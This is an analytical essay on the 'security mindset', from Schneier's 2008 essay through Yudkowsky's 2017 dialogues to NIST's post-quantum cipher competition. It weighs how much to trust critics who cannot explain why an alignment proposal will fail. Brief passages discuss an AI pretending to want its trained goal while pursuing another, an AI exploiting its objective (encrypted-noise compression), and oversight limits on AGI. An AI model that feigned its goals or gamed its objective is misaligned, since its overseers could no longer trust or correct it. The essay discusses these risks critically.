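# Security mindset as a claimed skill in judging AI alignment proposals

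## Where the idea of a security mindset comes from

"Security mindset" is a term from computer security for the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized it in a 2008 magazine essay. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, applied it to AI safety in a dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. He credited Schneier with the term and widened it from human attackers to any process that searches out a system's strange states. Some writers on AI safety now treat the habit as a rare skill that is hard to put into words, and say that people who have it see fatal flaws in plans for safe AI that others miss.

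A critic may read a researcher's plan for safe AI and say that it will fail, but be unable to fully explain why. An outsider then has to decide how much weight the critic's verdict deserves.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. An alignment proposal is a method that its author offers for others to judge as a way to make an advanced AI system safe, such as having one AI system check another's work. A failure mode is a specific way in which a system or proposal can go wrong. For example, the checker might share the blind spots of the system it checks. A tacit skill is an ability that a person can exercise but cannot fully state as rules. A radiologist may struggle to explain why a shadow on a scan looks like a tumour to her, but her colleagues will listen because biopsies have shown how often she is right. A critic of AI systems that nobody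 has built yet has no comparable results to point to, so it helps to know what "security mindset" meant in the field that named it.

### How things work and how they fail

Schneier's *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (*Wired*, 20 March 2008) opens with an ant farm that he and a friend had unpacked. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer writes an address so that the company can mail some. The friend was surprised that ants come by mail, but Schneier was more struck that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

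His other example was SmartWater, a liquid with a unique code that ties it to one household. The owner paints it on her valuables so that the police can trace them back to her if they are stolen. Schneier's first reaction, in *Smart Water* (2005), was that he would do better to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

Both jokes depend on the designers' assumption that the customer would write her own address on the card, or mark her own property. If she doesn't, the product still works as designed, but for a kind of customer the designers never considered. From such examples, Schneier argued that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make them fail, which means thinking like an attacker or a criminal. He blamed the lack of this habit for insecure voting machines, payment cards and medical devices,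 whose designers were too busy getting them to work.

He had often wondered how much of the mindset is innate, and he thought it far harder to teach than cryptography or even safecracking. He offered no data for this and called it speculation, but the later argument in AI relies on it heavily. The same essay ends, though, by saying that anyone can practise the mindset by asking of a device or a law, "How would I get round this?"

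The essay leaves out a follow-up on SmartWater. In *SmartWater Works*, written almost three years after his original joke, Schneier relayed a university study of more than 100 criminals, most of whom said that signs advertising SmartWater would put them off. Offenders' statements to interviewers are weak evidence of what they do, but they do bear on whether the product deters theft. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, had argued in *Tagging Technology* that Schneier's attack was fair but that the product might still be useful. Schneier had quickly spotted a real flaw, but it did not settle whether the product worked.

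### A course for noticing

Schneier wrote his essay in response to CSE 484, an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach the mindset. The university's computer-security instructors were already using the phrase a year earlier, when they told students in *Security Reviews* (2007) that the mindset was among the most important things they would learn and more durable than the details of any encryption mode.

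Kohno explained his aim in November 2007 on the UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog (2007). Imagine an advertisement for a new product, the Miracle Foo. Most people think that it looks good and wonder when they can have one. Someone with the mindset, or the makings of it, wonders whether an attacker could subvert it by doing such-and-such, and has already filled in the such-and-such. Kohno told students who recognised themselves in the former reaction not to worry, since practice would change it. (Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee, whose 2025 study followed computing students with almost no security training, found the makings there too, though patchy.)

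The practice was a weekly contribution to a public blog, including at least two "security reviews" over the ten-week term. For a review, as Kohno specified it on the course blog, a student picks a technology and then works through a fixed list:

- a summary of the product, with any assumptions about it spelled out;
- at least two assets worth protecting, and the security goal for each;
- at least two adversaries and the threats they pose;
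- at least two potential weaknesses;
- possible defences, an estimate of the risks, and conclusions.

Instructors at Washington were still assigning the exercise in spring 2025, in *CSE 484 / M584 Homework 1*, and by then they also asked students who would benefit and who would suffer if the product worked exactly as intended. Other colleges have lighter versions. In *Practicing your security mindset*, a 2024 assignment at Carleton College, students read Schneier's essay and then post devious observations of their own, each a sentence or two long, to a class chat channel.

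The 2025 homework does not require students to verify fully that the weaknesses they list are real. That is sensible in a first course, where the aim is to get people looking for weaknesses, but it means that a student can do the exercise well and still raise a false alarm by reporting a flaw in something sound. The exercise gives students practice in generating suspicions, but they have to get practice in sorting the good ones from the bad elsewhere, if they get it at all.

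Schneier's favourite example from the blog is a student's account of collecting her car from a Toyota service centre without her purse. She gave the attendant her last name, and the attendant had the car brought round, although she showed no identification, she had not dropped the car off, and the only name on file was her husband's. In her *Security Review* (2008), she described how a thief could do the same after learning a customer's name by listening at the counter in the morning or striking up a conversation on the customer shuttle. Schneier admired this. He mentioned that she also discussed whether the lax policy made sense, but he treated that as domain expertise, because the important thing to him was to notice the weakness and question it.

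He did not mention her conclusion that the dealership had no need to change anything. The owner would discover the theft when collecting the car, the police would have the number plate, the cameras might have the thief's face, and the penalties were heavy. She may be wrong, since by the figure she cites only two-thirds of stolen cars are recovered. But noticing the hole and deciding whether it mattered took different kinds of thinking, and on Schneier's account only the noticing belongs to the mindset. A critic who calls an alignment proposal *fatally* flawed is claiming both to have noticed a flaw and to have judged how much it matters.

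### Accidents, opponents and harmless failures

When Schneier reposted the essay on his blog as *The Security Mindset*, engineers objected within hours. Several wrote that they think about failure all day, and one commenter dismissed the idea of a special outlook as a way for security people to feel unique. Others attributed the mindset to ordinary professional care, like that of a lawyer considering how a contract could go wrong.

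Another reader, Pat Cahalan, gave the best answer. He said that engineers study what he called unintelligent failures, such as too much load on a beam, a flood under the foundations or lightning on a power line, while security people study failures that somebody has engineered. A test engineer with 17 years in an electronics plant agreed. He was professionally paranoid about equipment breaking down by itself and users hitting the wrong button, but gave little thought to sabotage.

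A comment under Felten's response to Schneier gives rough odds for the same failure happening by accident and by attack. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes, and the software finds the end by looking for the string a second time. If the string also occurred inside the attachment, the software would cut the file in the wrong place. The odds of that happening by chance are around one in 2^192, a number with 58 digits, so a programmer can reasonably ignore the risk. But if the software builds its "random" string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, an attacker who knows those can predict the string and plant it in a file. The odds then become something like one in a hundred. The programmer's estimate was right for accidents, but it doesn't apply to someone who is trying to cause the failure.

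Felten added to the idea in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, which he wrote for the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He asked why anyone should care if a stranger gets some ants, noting that even Schneier had not named any terrible consequence. He answered that people with the mindset dislike any case in which an adversary can produce an odd result, even one that does no direct harm, because a clever adversary can combine several such results into something dangerous.

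Felten's example was an email address. Some companies that sent bulk mail and didn't want replies used a made-up sender, donotreply@donotreply.com. They knew they didn't own the domain donotreply.com, and presumably assumed that any reply would vanish. But the domain was for sale, and Chet Faliszek had bought it in 2000 for fun, so the replies went to him. When a company had a customer's address wrong, the receiving mail system also sent him an automatic bounce message, sometimes with the original text attached. Faliszek received customer mail for Capital One and Merrill Lynch, and network diagrams and vulnerability data from a bank in Yardville, according to Shostack + Friends' *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008), a blog post on Brian Krebs's reporting for the *Washington Post*. Felten also lists bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

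There were two ways to avoid this, Felten wrote. A sender could have thought hard about everything that might ever arrive at that address and realised that some of it was sensitive. Or the sender could have reasoned that mail going to a stranger's domain looks harmless, that no good can come of it, and that a different address costs nothing. Thinking it through protects a company only if its staff are clever enough to foresee the bounced statements, while the blunt rule works whether they foresee them or not. (A fix was even to hand: one of Felten's readers pointed to RFC 2606, an internet standard that sets aside domain names for uses like this, so that nobody can register them.)

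This is probably the strongest reason in the early literature for listening to an objection that its author cannot fully explain. On Felten's view, a critic can be right to object to donotreply.com without knowing what harm will follow. But Felten's critic can still identify the fault, which is that the company does not control the domain. She cannot explain how that would lead to disaster, but this is a much smaller gap than being unable to say what is wrong at all. The rule is also persuasive because the repair required no sacrifice. When avoiding an oddity means abandoning the whole design, somebody has to estimate how likely the disaster is.

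### Percival's reply

The day after Schneier's essay appeared, Colin Percival, a programmer trained in mathematics, disagreed with it in *Security is Mathematics*, a post on his blog Daemonology. He accepted that the mindset exists and that security depends on it, but denied that it is unique to security people or especially hard to teach. He wrote that university mathematics departments had been teaching it for centuries.

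His evidence was an introductory analysis course he took in 1995 at Simon Fraser University in Canada, in which students prove the calculus they have already learned. The average mark on the first mid-term was 29%, and he was one of three students out of about 40 who scored above half. The exam consisted entirely of proofs, and a proof that misses one possible case is wrong. For example, a student might show that a function is continuous (its graph has no breaks) and then assume it is differentiable (its graph has a definite slope at every point). But the graph of the absolute value of *x* has no breaks and has a sharp corner at zero, so the step is invalid even if the final result is true.

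Percival thought this was the same act as noticing the ant-farm card, because both involve catching an assumption that nobody has justified. His example came from his doctoral thesis on string matching. To bound the error of a randomised algorithm, he needed to know that a certain range contains enough prime numbers. Most computer scientists, he wrote, would have assumed that primes "behave randomly" and moved on. He spent a page proving that the range from *x* to *x*(1 + 2/log *x*) always contains at least *x*/(log *x*)² primes, about half the number one would expect.

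Programmers soon find and fix common bugs, so the ones that survive to become security holes need something unusual to trigger them, such as an enormous input, a corrupted file, or a network connection that closes at exactly the wrong moment. People who write proofs have to look for unusual cases. When Percival writes security-critical code, he keeps a proof in his head because asking how he would prove the code correct forces him to consider them. He recommended four years in a mathematics department to anyone who wants to understand security.

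He was a little unfair to Schneier, who had called the mindset hard to teach but never impossible. His exam is also weaker evidence than he supposed. He describes the course as the one that decides who gets a mathematics degree. If most of the class fails a test of rigour and the people who pass become mathematicians, then mathematicians will be rigorous whether or not anybody taught them to be. Three students out of 40 is consistent with teaching that had barely begun to work, but also with three people having arrived with the knack.

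Two of Schneier's readers questioned Percival's comparison between mathematics and security. Cahalan noted that mathematical systems are usually closed, with all their assumptions stated, while real security systems are usually open. For example, an attacker who cannot break a cipher may instead time the machine that runs it. Henning Makholm thought that Percival had picked the wrong part of mathematics, because checking a proof takes only rigour, but finding one often means playing the adversary. A mathematician guesses that some conditions guarantee a result, then tries hard to build a case that meets the conditions and breaks the result. That is close to what Schneier described, and a student can pass many exams without doing much of it.

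### Who ought to have the skill

This disagreement is partly about what "security mindset" means. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, whose study *The security mindset* is based on interviews with 21 people in cybersecurity, noted that the term has no common definition. But Schneier and Percival also disagree about what to expect of people.

If Schneier is right, the security mindset should be common among good security professionals and often missing in able engineers, even those who know their own systems well. Further technical training should do little to give it to them. People who have the mindset should look for weaknesses in shops and polling stations as readily as in computer systems, since by his account they cannot help it, so they should also find holes in designs from fields they have never studied.

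If Percival is right, training in proof should be the best predictor of skill at spotting unjustified assumptions. Mathematicians with no security background should do about as well as security professionals once they have learned how the system in question works, and security staff without training in proof should do worse. Skill should also grow with years of study in anyone who keeps at it. The engineers who objected to the essay would disagree with both men. They would expect people in each trade to learn the kinds of failure common in that trade, so someone who is good at spotting problems in one trade should be only average in another.

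The disagreement also affects how much to trust a critic who cannot say why a plan will fail. In Percival's version, a skilled critic should be able to point to the flaw in an alignment proposal, just as an examiner who marks a proof wrong can point to the line where the student assumed too much. A critic who cannot do this has given little reason to believe her. In Schneier's version, noticing a flaw comes before explaining it, and some people may notice one well before they can describe it. Their unexplained verdicts could then deserve real weight, but only if someone has checked how often such verdicts are right.

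## Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogues and the claim about alignment

Yudkowsky agreed with Schneier that the security mindset is hard to teach, but he thought it had two parts, and that people who have only the easier one can overestimate how safe they are. He argued this in two fictional dialogues that he posted a day apart in November 2017. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet, asks Coral, a computer-security professional, why secure software needs special skills. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber returns for help with a start-up she has invested in. Coral wins nearly every exchange, and Yudkowsky occasionally interrupts the story to apply her argument to AI.

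Coral calls the easier part "ordinary paranoia". A programmer who has it imagines attacks, including strange and clever ones, and blocks each one. Amber suggests calling the harder part "deep security", and Coral accepts the name without much enthusiasm. Someone with deep security looks at the reasons for believing a system is safe, finds the assumptions among them, and tries to redesign the system so that it no longer needs those assumptions. Coral counts Schneier's remark about mailing ants to strangers as ordinary paranoia, and warns that people who can spot that trick should not assume they would also have seen what was wrong with donotreply.com.

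### The password file

The simplest way for a computer to check passwords is to compare them against a file that lists every user's password. The simplest attack is to read that file.

An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a special part of the disk that only special code can reach. This bothers Coral because that code runs less often than the rest, so it is more likely to contain unnoticed bugs. There may also be a way to read the disk without going through the special code.

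Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker can steal the key too. Amber replies that the attacker now has to steal two things. Coral asks why she shouldn't then use seven keys hidden in seven places. Amber feels that this is silly but cannot say why.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral can explain why protecting a file with seven hidden keys is less secure than it seems. If an attacker had an independent one in ten chance of getting past each key, seven keys would cut his chances to one in ten million. But an attacker who already has the file and the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and he can use it to take the other five. The extra hiding places may even help him, since the code that hides the fourth key could contain the bug that lets him in.

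Her own solution is to store no passwords. When a user picks a password, the computer runs it through a one-way hash and keeps only the result. A one-way hash is a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. At the next login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the two results. An attacker who reads the file gets only hashes, which the login page will not accept as passwords, and he cannot trick the computer into decrypting them because it has no way to do so.

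Coral still restricts access to the file, in case the hash function turns out to be weak. She also adds a "salt", a random string that the computer mixes into each password before hashing. This protects users who chose poor passwords from an attacker with a ready-made table of hashes of common passwords. The system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret, though it can still fail if someone's password is "password", or if an attacker reads a password from memory as the user logs in.

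Coral explains all this in a few minutes, and a reader with no talent for security can see that the hash is better than the seven keys. She cannot pass on the ability to think of the next such idea. That skill may be tacit, but she can explain her verdict on Amber's design, so the password example lends little support to a critic who says that an alignment proposal will fail and cannot say why.

### Search without an enemy

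Amber concludes that security is hard because the enemy may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral says this is almost right, but that the enemy's search matters more than the enemy himself.

She imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte (8,000 bits) of input at a time, so there are roughly 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave and that it receives a billion inputs a second. If the inputs are unrelated to the program's weaknesses, each has about a one in 10^2300 chance of causing trouble, and the program will run until the end of the universe without an accident. Someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input may still find one, but no matter how clever he is, he can't if none exist.

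Yudkowsky calls what the searcher adds optimisation pressure, which can come from any process that seeks particular outcomes and so pushes a system into states its designer never considered. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a wiki where Yudkowsky set out many of his views on alignment, illustrates how little information such a search needs. A builder locks a password-checking program in a fortress and proves mathematically that it only ever replies "Yep" or "Nope". But the proof doesn't cover how long the program takes to reply. The program compares a guess with the real password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. If the password is 20 lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, far too many to try. An attacker who times the refusals can instead find the letters one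 by one, with at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out network delays.

An AI system that maximises something is also searching for options that score highly. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, once suggested that a system with the goal of compressing its sensory data better would take up science and art, since both reveal patterns. They do, but Arbital describes an option that scores much higher. The system could build devices that produce encrypted strings of zeros, which look like noise, and then reveal the key, so that a huge amount of data suddenly compresses to almost nothing. Schmidhuber overlooked this option, and nobody has to be hostile for the system to find it.

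Yudkowsky discussed with someone how to stop an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, from doing too much unsupervised thinking if it had a breakthrough overnight. The other person thought that so fast a gain was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it should not be anyone's job to guess the speed. In his view, the programmers should have the system measure its own improvement and stop after a set amount until someone has checked it. They should also let it use only methods that an operator has approved, so that the programmers' safety does not depend on the operator noticing a bad one in time.

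This resembles the hash in that the design no longer relies on a guess, but it does rely on the measurement working, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. A system that waits for approval is also slower than one that does not, whereas hashing passwords adds almost no delay.

A commenter on the Arbital article, who reported fairly mild disagreements with Yudkowsky's colleagues, considered the comparison between alignment and security in two cases. In the first, someone optimises a system for X, gets X and regrets it, as in Schmidhuber's case. The comparison seemed easy to defend there. In the second, someone trains a system for X and gets one that pursues Y, because Y was correlated with X during training. The commenter agreed that this could happen, but saw only an assertion in the article that it was like facing an intelligent attacker.

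The reply was that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and produced people who need technical training even to understand what they were selected for. A sufficiently advanced system that wanted Y might also pretend to want X, and then its developers really would face something like an attacker. That is a good answer if training produces such systems. The commenter had already called it "considerably more speculative" to assume that it may do so whenever it achieves something impressive. (Quintin Pope's objection in 2023, that machine learning is not like computer security, goes further.)

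The commenter also preferred to find workable methods first and apply the security mindset to them afterwards. Security writers tend to present a choice between extra work and failure, but the commenter argued that in alignment the choice may be between two ways of failing, since nobody will use a method that makes AI a hundred times as expensive to run, however safe it is. The commenter guessed that finding workable methods first would have been the right order in the early days of cryptography too.

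### Writing down the safety story

Amber asks how someone with a talent for deep security could train it. Coral knows of exercises for ordinary paranoia, such as an exam that asks for the first 100 digits of pi, which students can pass only by finding a way to cheat. Her one suggestion for deep security, which she expects not to work, is to write down the safety story, the whole argument for believing that the system is safe. The person would then check that it includes every factual assumption and ask whether they believe each one.

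The story must consist of neutral facts, with no mention of what the writer wants to happen. Amber finds this hard, and Coral has to supply some of the steps herself:

1. Amber's first attempt, "The login system works to keep out attackers", only states the hope.
2. "Nobody can guess the password", which Coral offers as a rough draft, predicts that the attacker will fail without giving a reason.
3. Amber's next answers, that the password is "too hard" to guess or has high enough entropy, still depend on what she wants, because her wishes decide how much is enough.
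4. After Amber gives up, Coral states what she was hoping for: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. These are claims that someone could check.

A password with 50 bits of entropy is as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses, which have about 1.1 × 10^15 possible results. Coral gets the limit on guesses by assuming that the system refuses attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so he gets at most 780 billion guesses, which is under a trillion. His chance of finding a particular password is therefore about one in 1,400.

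Coral's safety story still has a gap, because the one-second rule limits only guesses made through the login page. An attacker who has stolen the file of hashes can test guesses on his own machines, and at a billion a second he would get through every 50-bit password in 13 days. (A deliberately slow hash function would hold him up for much longer.) Coral stored hashes so that the system would be safe even if somebody read the file, yet her story depends on the unstated assumption that nobody has. This supports her exercise, since the gap is easy to find once the numbers are written down, and "too hard to guess" would have hidden it. It also shows that an expert can leave an assumption out of a short safety story about a familiar system.

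Yudkowsky wrote that he was trying to do the same for AGI. He wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with statements about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, and which networks it can and cannot reach. He admitted that his own attempt still contained too much about goals. Alignment was also far from the password case, where an engineer can look up the rate limit and count the connections. His sample statement refers to a region of possible networks "with properties P" but does not say what P is.

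LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky posted the dialogues, has a wiki entry on *security mindset*. According to the entry, a good security argument must make as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, and its conclusion must guarantee something worth having. The entry distinguishes the mindset needed to build such an argument from the one needed to find holes in it. If that is right, a critic who is good at finding flaws in alignment proposals may not be good at judging whether a sound one is possible.

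### Five claims about people

Much of both dialogues is about who has the skill. Coral makes five separate claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject others:

- The skill is hard to express. Coral calls it "a quality of thinking that is not entirely effable".
- It is rare. "People with deep security mindset are both rare and rarely appreciated."
- It is separate from other abilities, "a distinct cognitive talent from g factor or even programming ability". (The g factor is psychologists' measure of general intelligence.)
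- Recognition works in one direction. "People with security mindset can notice when other people lack it", but she doubts that an ordinary paranoid could tell a real expert from an impostor.
- A leader's attitude can be enough to judge a project. If people do not worry about failure without prompting, "then they cannot do security, period".

Coral qualifies some of this. She says that talent benefits greatly from practice and that she is not talking about "untrainable genius".

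Coral's main evidence is the state of the Internet. She argues that it would be far more secure if a few maxims could teach the skill, if the skill came with intelligence, or if investors could reliably pick people who have it. Three of her claims therefore rest on the same fact, which has another explanation. The first commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, doubted that firms with weak security were making a mistake. The commenter argued that thieves already have most people's credit-card details, that the losses are small, and that banks usually refund them. Firms would go under if fraud cost them 100 times as much, but they think that unlikely, so they buy only some of the protection on offer. On this account, the Internet is insecure because better security is not worth the price, so its insecurity is weak evidence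 that the skill is rare.

Another reader tentatively took Schneier's side, arguing that many small holes should make a firm less sure of its own estimates, since the holes might grow, and that the firm should take little comfort from other firms' lack of worry. This is a reason for a firm to spend more on security, but it does not support Coral's inference from the state of the Internet that talent is scarce.

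Coral cites login pages as evidence that security mindset is rare. Many websites require a mixture of capitals, digits and punctuation, so they accept "Password1!" and reject "correct horse battery staple", which is much harder to guess. They should have measured entropy instead. Coral infers that nobody at these companies had both the skill and the standing to object.

A critic replied that checking a password's entropy is harder than it sounds, because entropy depends on how somebody chose the password, and the website receives only the password itself. There are about 7 × 10^35 strings of between 6 and 20 letters and digits, and one picked at random would be an excellent password, but "password123" is also one of those strings. Coral is right that the usual rule rejects some good passwords, but the companies had not overlooked an easy alternative.

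The same critic complained that the dialogues present the skill as innate without supporting the idea. A defender agreed that Yudkowsky had not given much evidence that people often cannot learn it, but thought he was trying to bring a hypothesis to readers' attention and describe his own view rather than defend it in detail.

Amber doubts that there are two skills, because the hash looks to her like a cleverer version of her own ideas. Coral concedes that "real-world categories are often fuzzy" but still thinks that different kinds of thinking produced the hash and Amber's ideas. One reader, who had just taken a computer-security course, thought both skills lay on a single scale and reported that the exam scores had one peak, where two kinds of student might have produced two. This is weak evidence, because an exam also tests what students have memorised, and if one student in fifty had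 deep security, the second peak would be too small to see. If there is a single scale, good engineers can improve until they can check an expert's reasoning for themselves, but if there are two skills, some will never be able to and will have to decide whom to trust.

Two readers thought that outsiders could learn whom to trust. One described a medical-equipment company that made one of its own developers head of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire good people. The other suggested building an isolated copy of the system and paying anyone who breaks it. Someone replied that companies often refuse to pay for bugs that seem unimportant to the person in charge, which is the same problem Coral raises.

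Arbital has a stricter test for people who claim to be experts in AI safety, borrowed from Schneier: "Show me what you've broken". They should have a record of finding flaws in proposed solutions, preferably flaws they can demonstrate and not just argue for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, used a version of this test on new researchers. They had to write a short program that would do something useful, or failing that destroy the world, if it ran on an impossibly powerful computer. Senior colleagues then argued over what the program would really do. According to the article, researchers prove themselves with arguments that other researchers can follow. That standard leaves much less room for unexplained verdicts than Coral does.

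### Mr. Topaz and the odds

Amber's start-up has raised $100 million to build drones that will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods. The company plans to think about security once it has a working prototype and a small pilot. When Amber asks its head, Mr. Topaz, whether someone might trick the drones into handing over money, he says of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone.

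Coral decides from this that the project is hopeless, because Mr. Topaz is imagining how his system will work and seems offended at the idea that it might not. She has not met him and allows that Amber may have misrepresented him, but she considers her quick judgement "a hell of a good guess" if the description is accurate. One reader remarked that everything in the dialogue applies directly if "AGI research lab" replaces the drone company. On that reading, Coral's rule would let a critic dismiss a laboratory's safety work after hearing how its leader talks about risk, before reading any of its proposals.

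Amber asks Coral to help anyway, since raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1, so if tactful advice made his odds five times better, they would still be 200,000 to 1 against. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance (odds of 15 to 85) to about 47% (odds of 75 to 85).

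| Chance before | Odds of success | Odds after fivefold improvement | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 : 1,000,000 | 5 : 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | 5 : 99 | 4.8% |
| 15% | 15 : 85 | 75 : 85 | 47% |
| 50% | 50 : 50 | 250 : 50 | 83% |
| 95% | 95 : 5 | 475 : 5 | 99% |

A graph of the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds is the S-shaped logistic curve in the dialogue's title. It rises slowly at both ends and steeply in the middle.

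The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the starting figure. One critic asked whether Coral could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. If there is a 1% chance that she has misjudged Mr. Topaz, and his project would then have a 15% chance of success, his overall chance is at least 0.15%, which is 1,500 times her estimate. The project would still be a poor investment, so her advice would still hold. But if she is wrong about one leader in three, his chance is at least 5%, and Amber has good reason to try.

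The critic also gave PayPal as an example of a company whose leader might have failed Coral's test. Its founders had not expected fraud to be a problem, yet the company succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud. This one famous success counts against the claim "cannot do security, period", but it cannot show how often careless founders learn in time.

### Writing the list unprompted

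Yudkowsky made a similar claim about his own field, in stronger terms, in *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, June 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He wrote that he had worked out these reasons without anyone persuading him, and that he had little hope of real alignment work from people who wait for a persuasive argument. He described the ability to notice lethal difficulties unaided as "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery to me" and said he did not know how to train it. He thought it "probably relates" to security mindset, a refusal to follow scripts, and an ability to work in a field that is in chaos.

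Yudkowsky added that reading the list cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, which takes "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". He was sure that some of his analysis was mistaken, and said that finding and fixing the mistakes would take the same ability. Nobody else had written such a list, which he took as a sign that only one person in the world could, though he allowed that others might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly.

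A simpler explanation for some of the silence is that researchers might have noticed many of the same difficulties but thought them serious but solvable, so they had no reason to write a list of lethal ones. Under Yudkowsky's test, their disagreement would count as a lack of skill. No one can take the test now, because he has published the answers.

He also claimed that every existing plan for surviving AGI falls at once when he points out the "giant visible gaping holes" in it. Readers can at least check whether each hole he points out is there, as they can with the flaws in Amber's password file. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares again drew a comparison with computer security in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

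*AGI Ruin* is less hopeful than the Arbital article about whether others can check who has the skill. Yudkowsky wrote that proven geniuses from fields with quick, clear feedback might do much worse without that feedback, and that they probably could not tell good alignment work from bad. He wrote that funders could not tell either unless he stood over their shoulders. He may be right that success in such fields does not carry over to alignment, but they are the fields where an outsider can most easily check whether a person who claims to see fatal flaws is usually right.

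## A cipher competition in which expert judgement left a public record

Cryptographers get the quick, clear feedback that alignment researchers lack. Someone who says a cipher is weak can often prove it by decrypting a message without the key. Cryptographers have also left an unusually full record of which flaws they saw and when, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited them to attack one another's designs in public.

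NIST opened the competition in December 2016. Much of the encryption on the Internet depends on problems such as factoring large numbers, which a big enough quantum computer could solve. NIST wanted replacements that such a computer couldn't break.

### Open submissions, public attack

Any team could enter by publishing a specification, working code and an estimate of how hard its design would be to break. Some designs were for agreeing on a secret key and others were for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, but both are loosely called ciphers here. Breaking a design had to take at least as much computation as finding the key of AES-128, a standard cipher with 2^128 possible keys.

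NIST accepted 69 submissions and posted them in December 2017. Anyone could send an attack to a public mailing list, where the designers could reply or propose a repair. At the end of each round, NIST dropped some candidates and kept the rest for further scrutiny. It continued this way in a later contest for signatures, where Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged readers of the list to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

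According to *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020), cryptographers had attacked eight of the designs by the end of 2017, days after the designs appeared. One of the eight, HK17, had a claimed security level of 128 bits, but the attack on it took about 65,000 simple computations, a fraction of a second's work. A year later, a speaker at 35C3 (2018), a hackers' congress in Germany, put the number of designs attacked at 22 or more.

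### Half of the submissions failed

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design several of the submissions and often criticises NIST, later reviewed the literature on all 69. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts a design as broken only if a known attack on its smallest version was clearly easier than an attack on AES-128. Bernstein left out bugs in the accompanying code and gave designs the benefit of the doubt where it was unclear how hard an attack was, so he warned that the real failure rate could be much higher. He also published his list of attacks, so readers can check his count without trusting his opinion of NIST.

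| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first round | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken when the first round ended | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and NIST kept them | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, and NIST dropped them | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Public attacks had eliminated 21 weak designs by the end of the first round, but a quarter of the survivors have been broken since. None of the 33 breaks needed a quantum computer, although resistance to quantum computers was the point of the competition. Bernstein suspects that NIST's rules played a part, because the limit for ordinary computers was usually easier to beat than the limit for quantum computers, so cryptanalysts had little reason to work on quantum attacks.

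The bottom two rows count against trusting expert judgement. NIST's staff had read the same attacks as everyone else, yet they kept 10 of the 12 designs that later failed. Bernstein calculated that a random choice of 28 of the 48 designs would have had less than a one in a hundred chance of doing so badly.

That overstates the case, as he partly acknowledged, because the failures were not independent. Four of the ten used closely related mathematics and were broken in a single paper, and two were sister designs broken in another. If each of those groups counts as one design, 6 of the 24 designs NIST kept failed, compared with 2 of the 20 it dropped. A random choice would do at least that badly about one time in five. Cryptanalysts may also have spent more time on the designs NIST kept, and NIST was choosing for speed and variety as well as security.

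Still, the figures don't show that NIST could tell which unbroken designs were sound. NIST also explained little of its reasoning. According to Bernstein, it never said how it chose 17 of the 20 unbroken designs it dropped, and it gave "uniqueness and elegance" as part of the reason for keeping a few others. This is about as close as the competition came to testing expert verdicts without stated reasons, and those verdicts did no better than chance.

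### Rainbow and SIKE

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the Rainbow signature scheme in 2005. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. Such equations are very hard to solve in general, but the signer knows a hidden layered structure that makes them easy. Beullens wrote in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022) that research on attacking Rainbow seemed to have settled down after 2008, until the competition revived it. By 2020 Rainbow was a finalist.

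In February 2022, Ward Beullens showed how to work out a Rainbow secret key from the public key. For the smallest version submitted to the second round, this took an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. Rainbow had lasted 17 years, including four in the competition.

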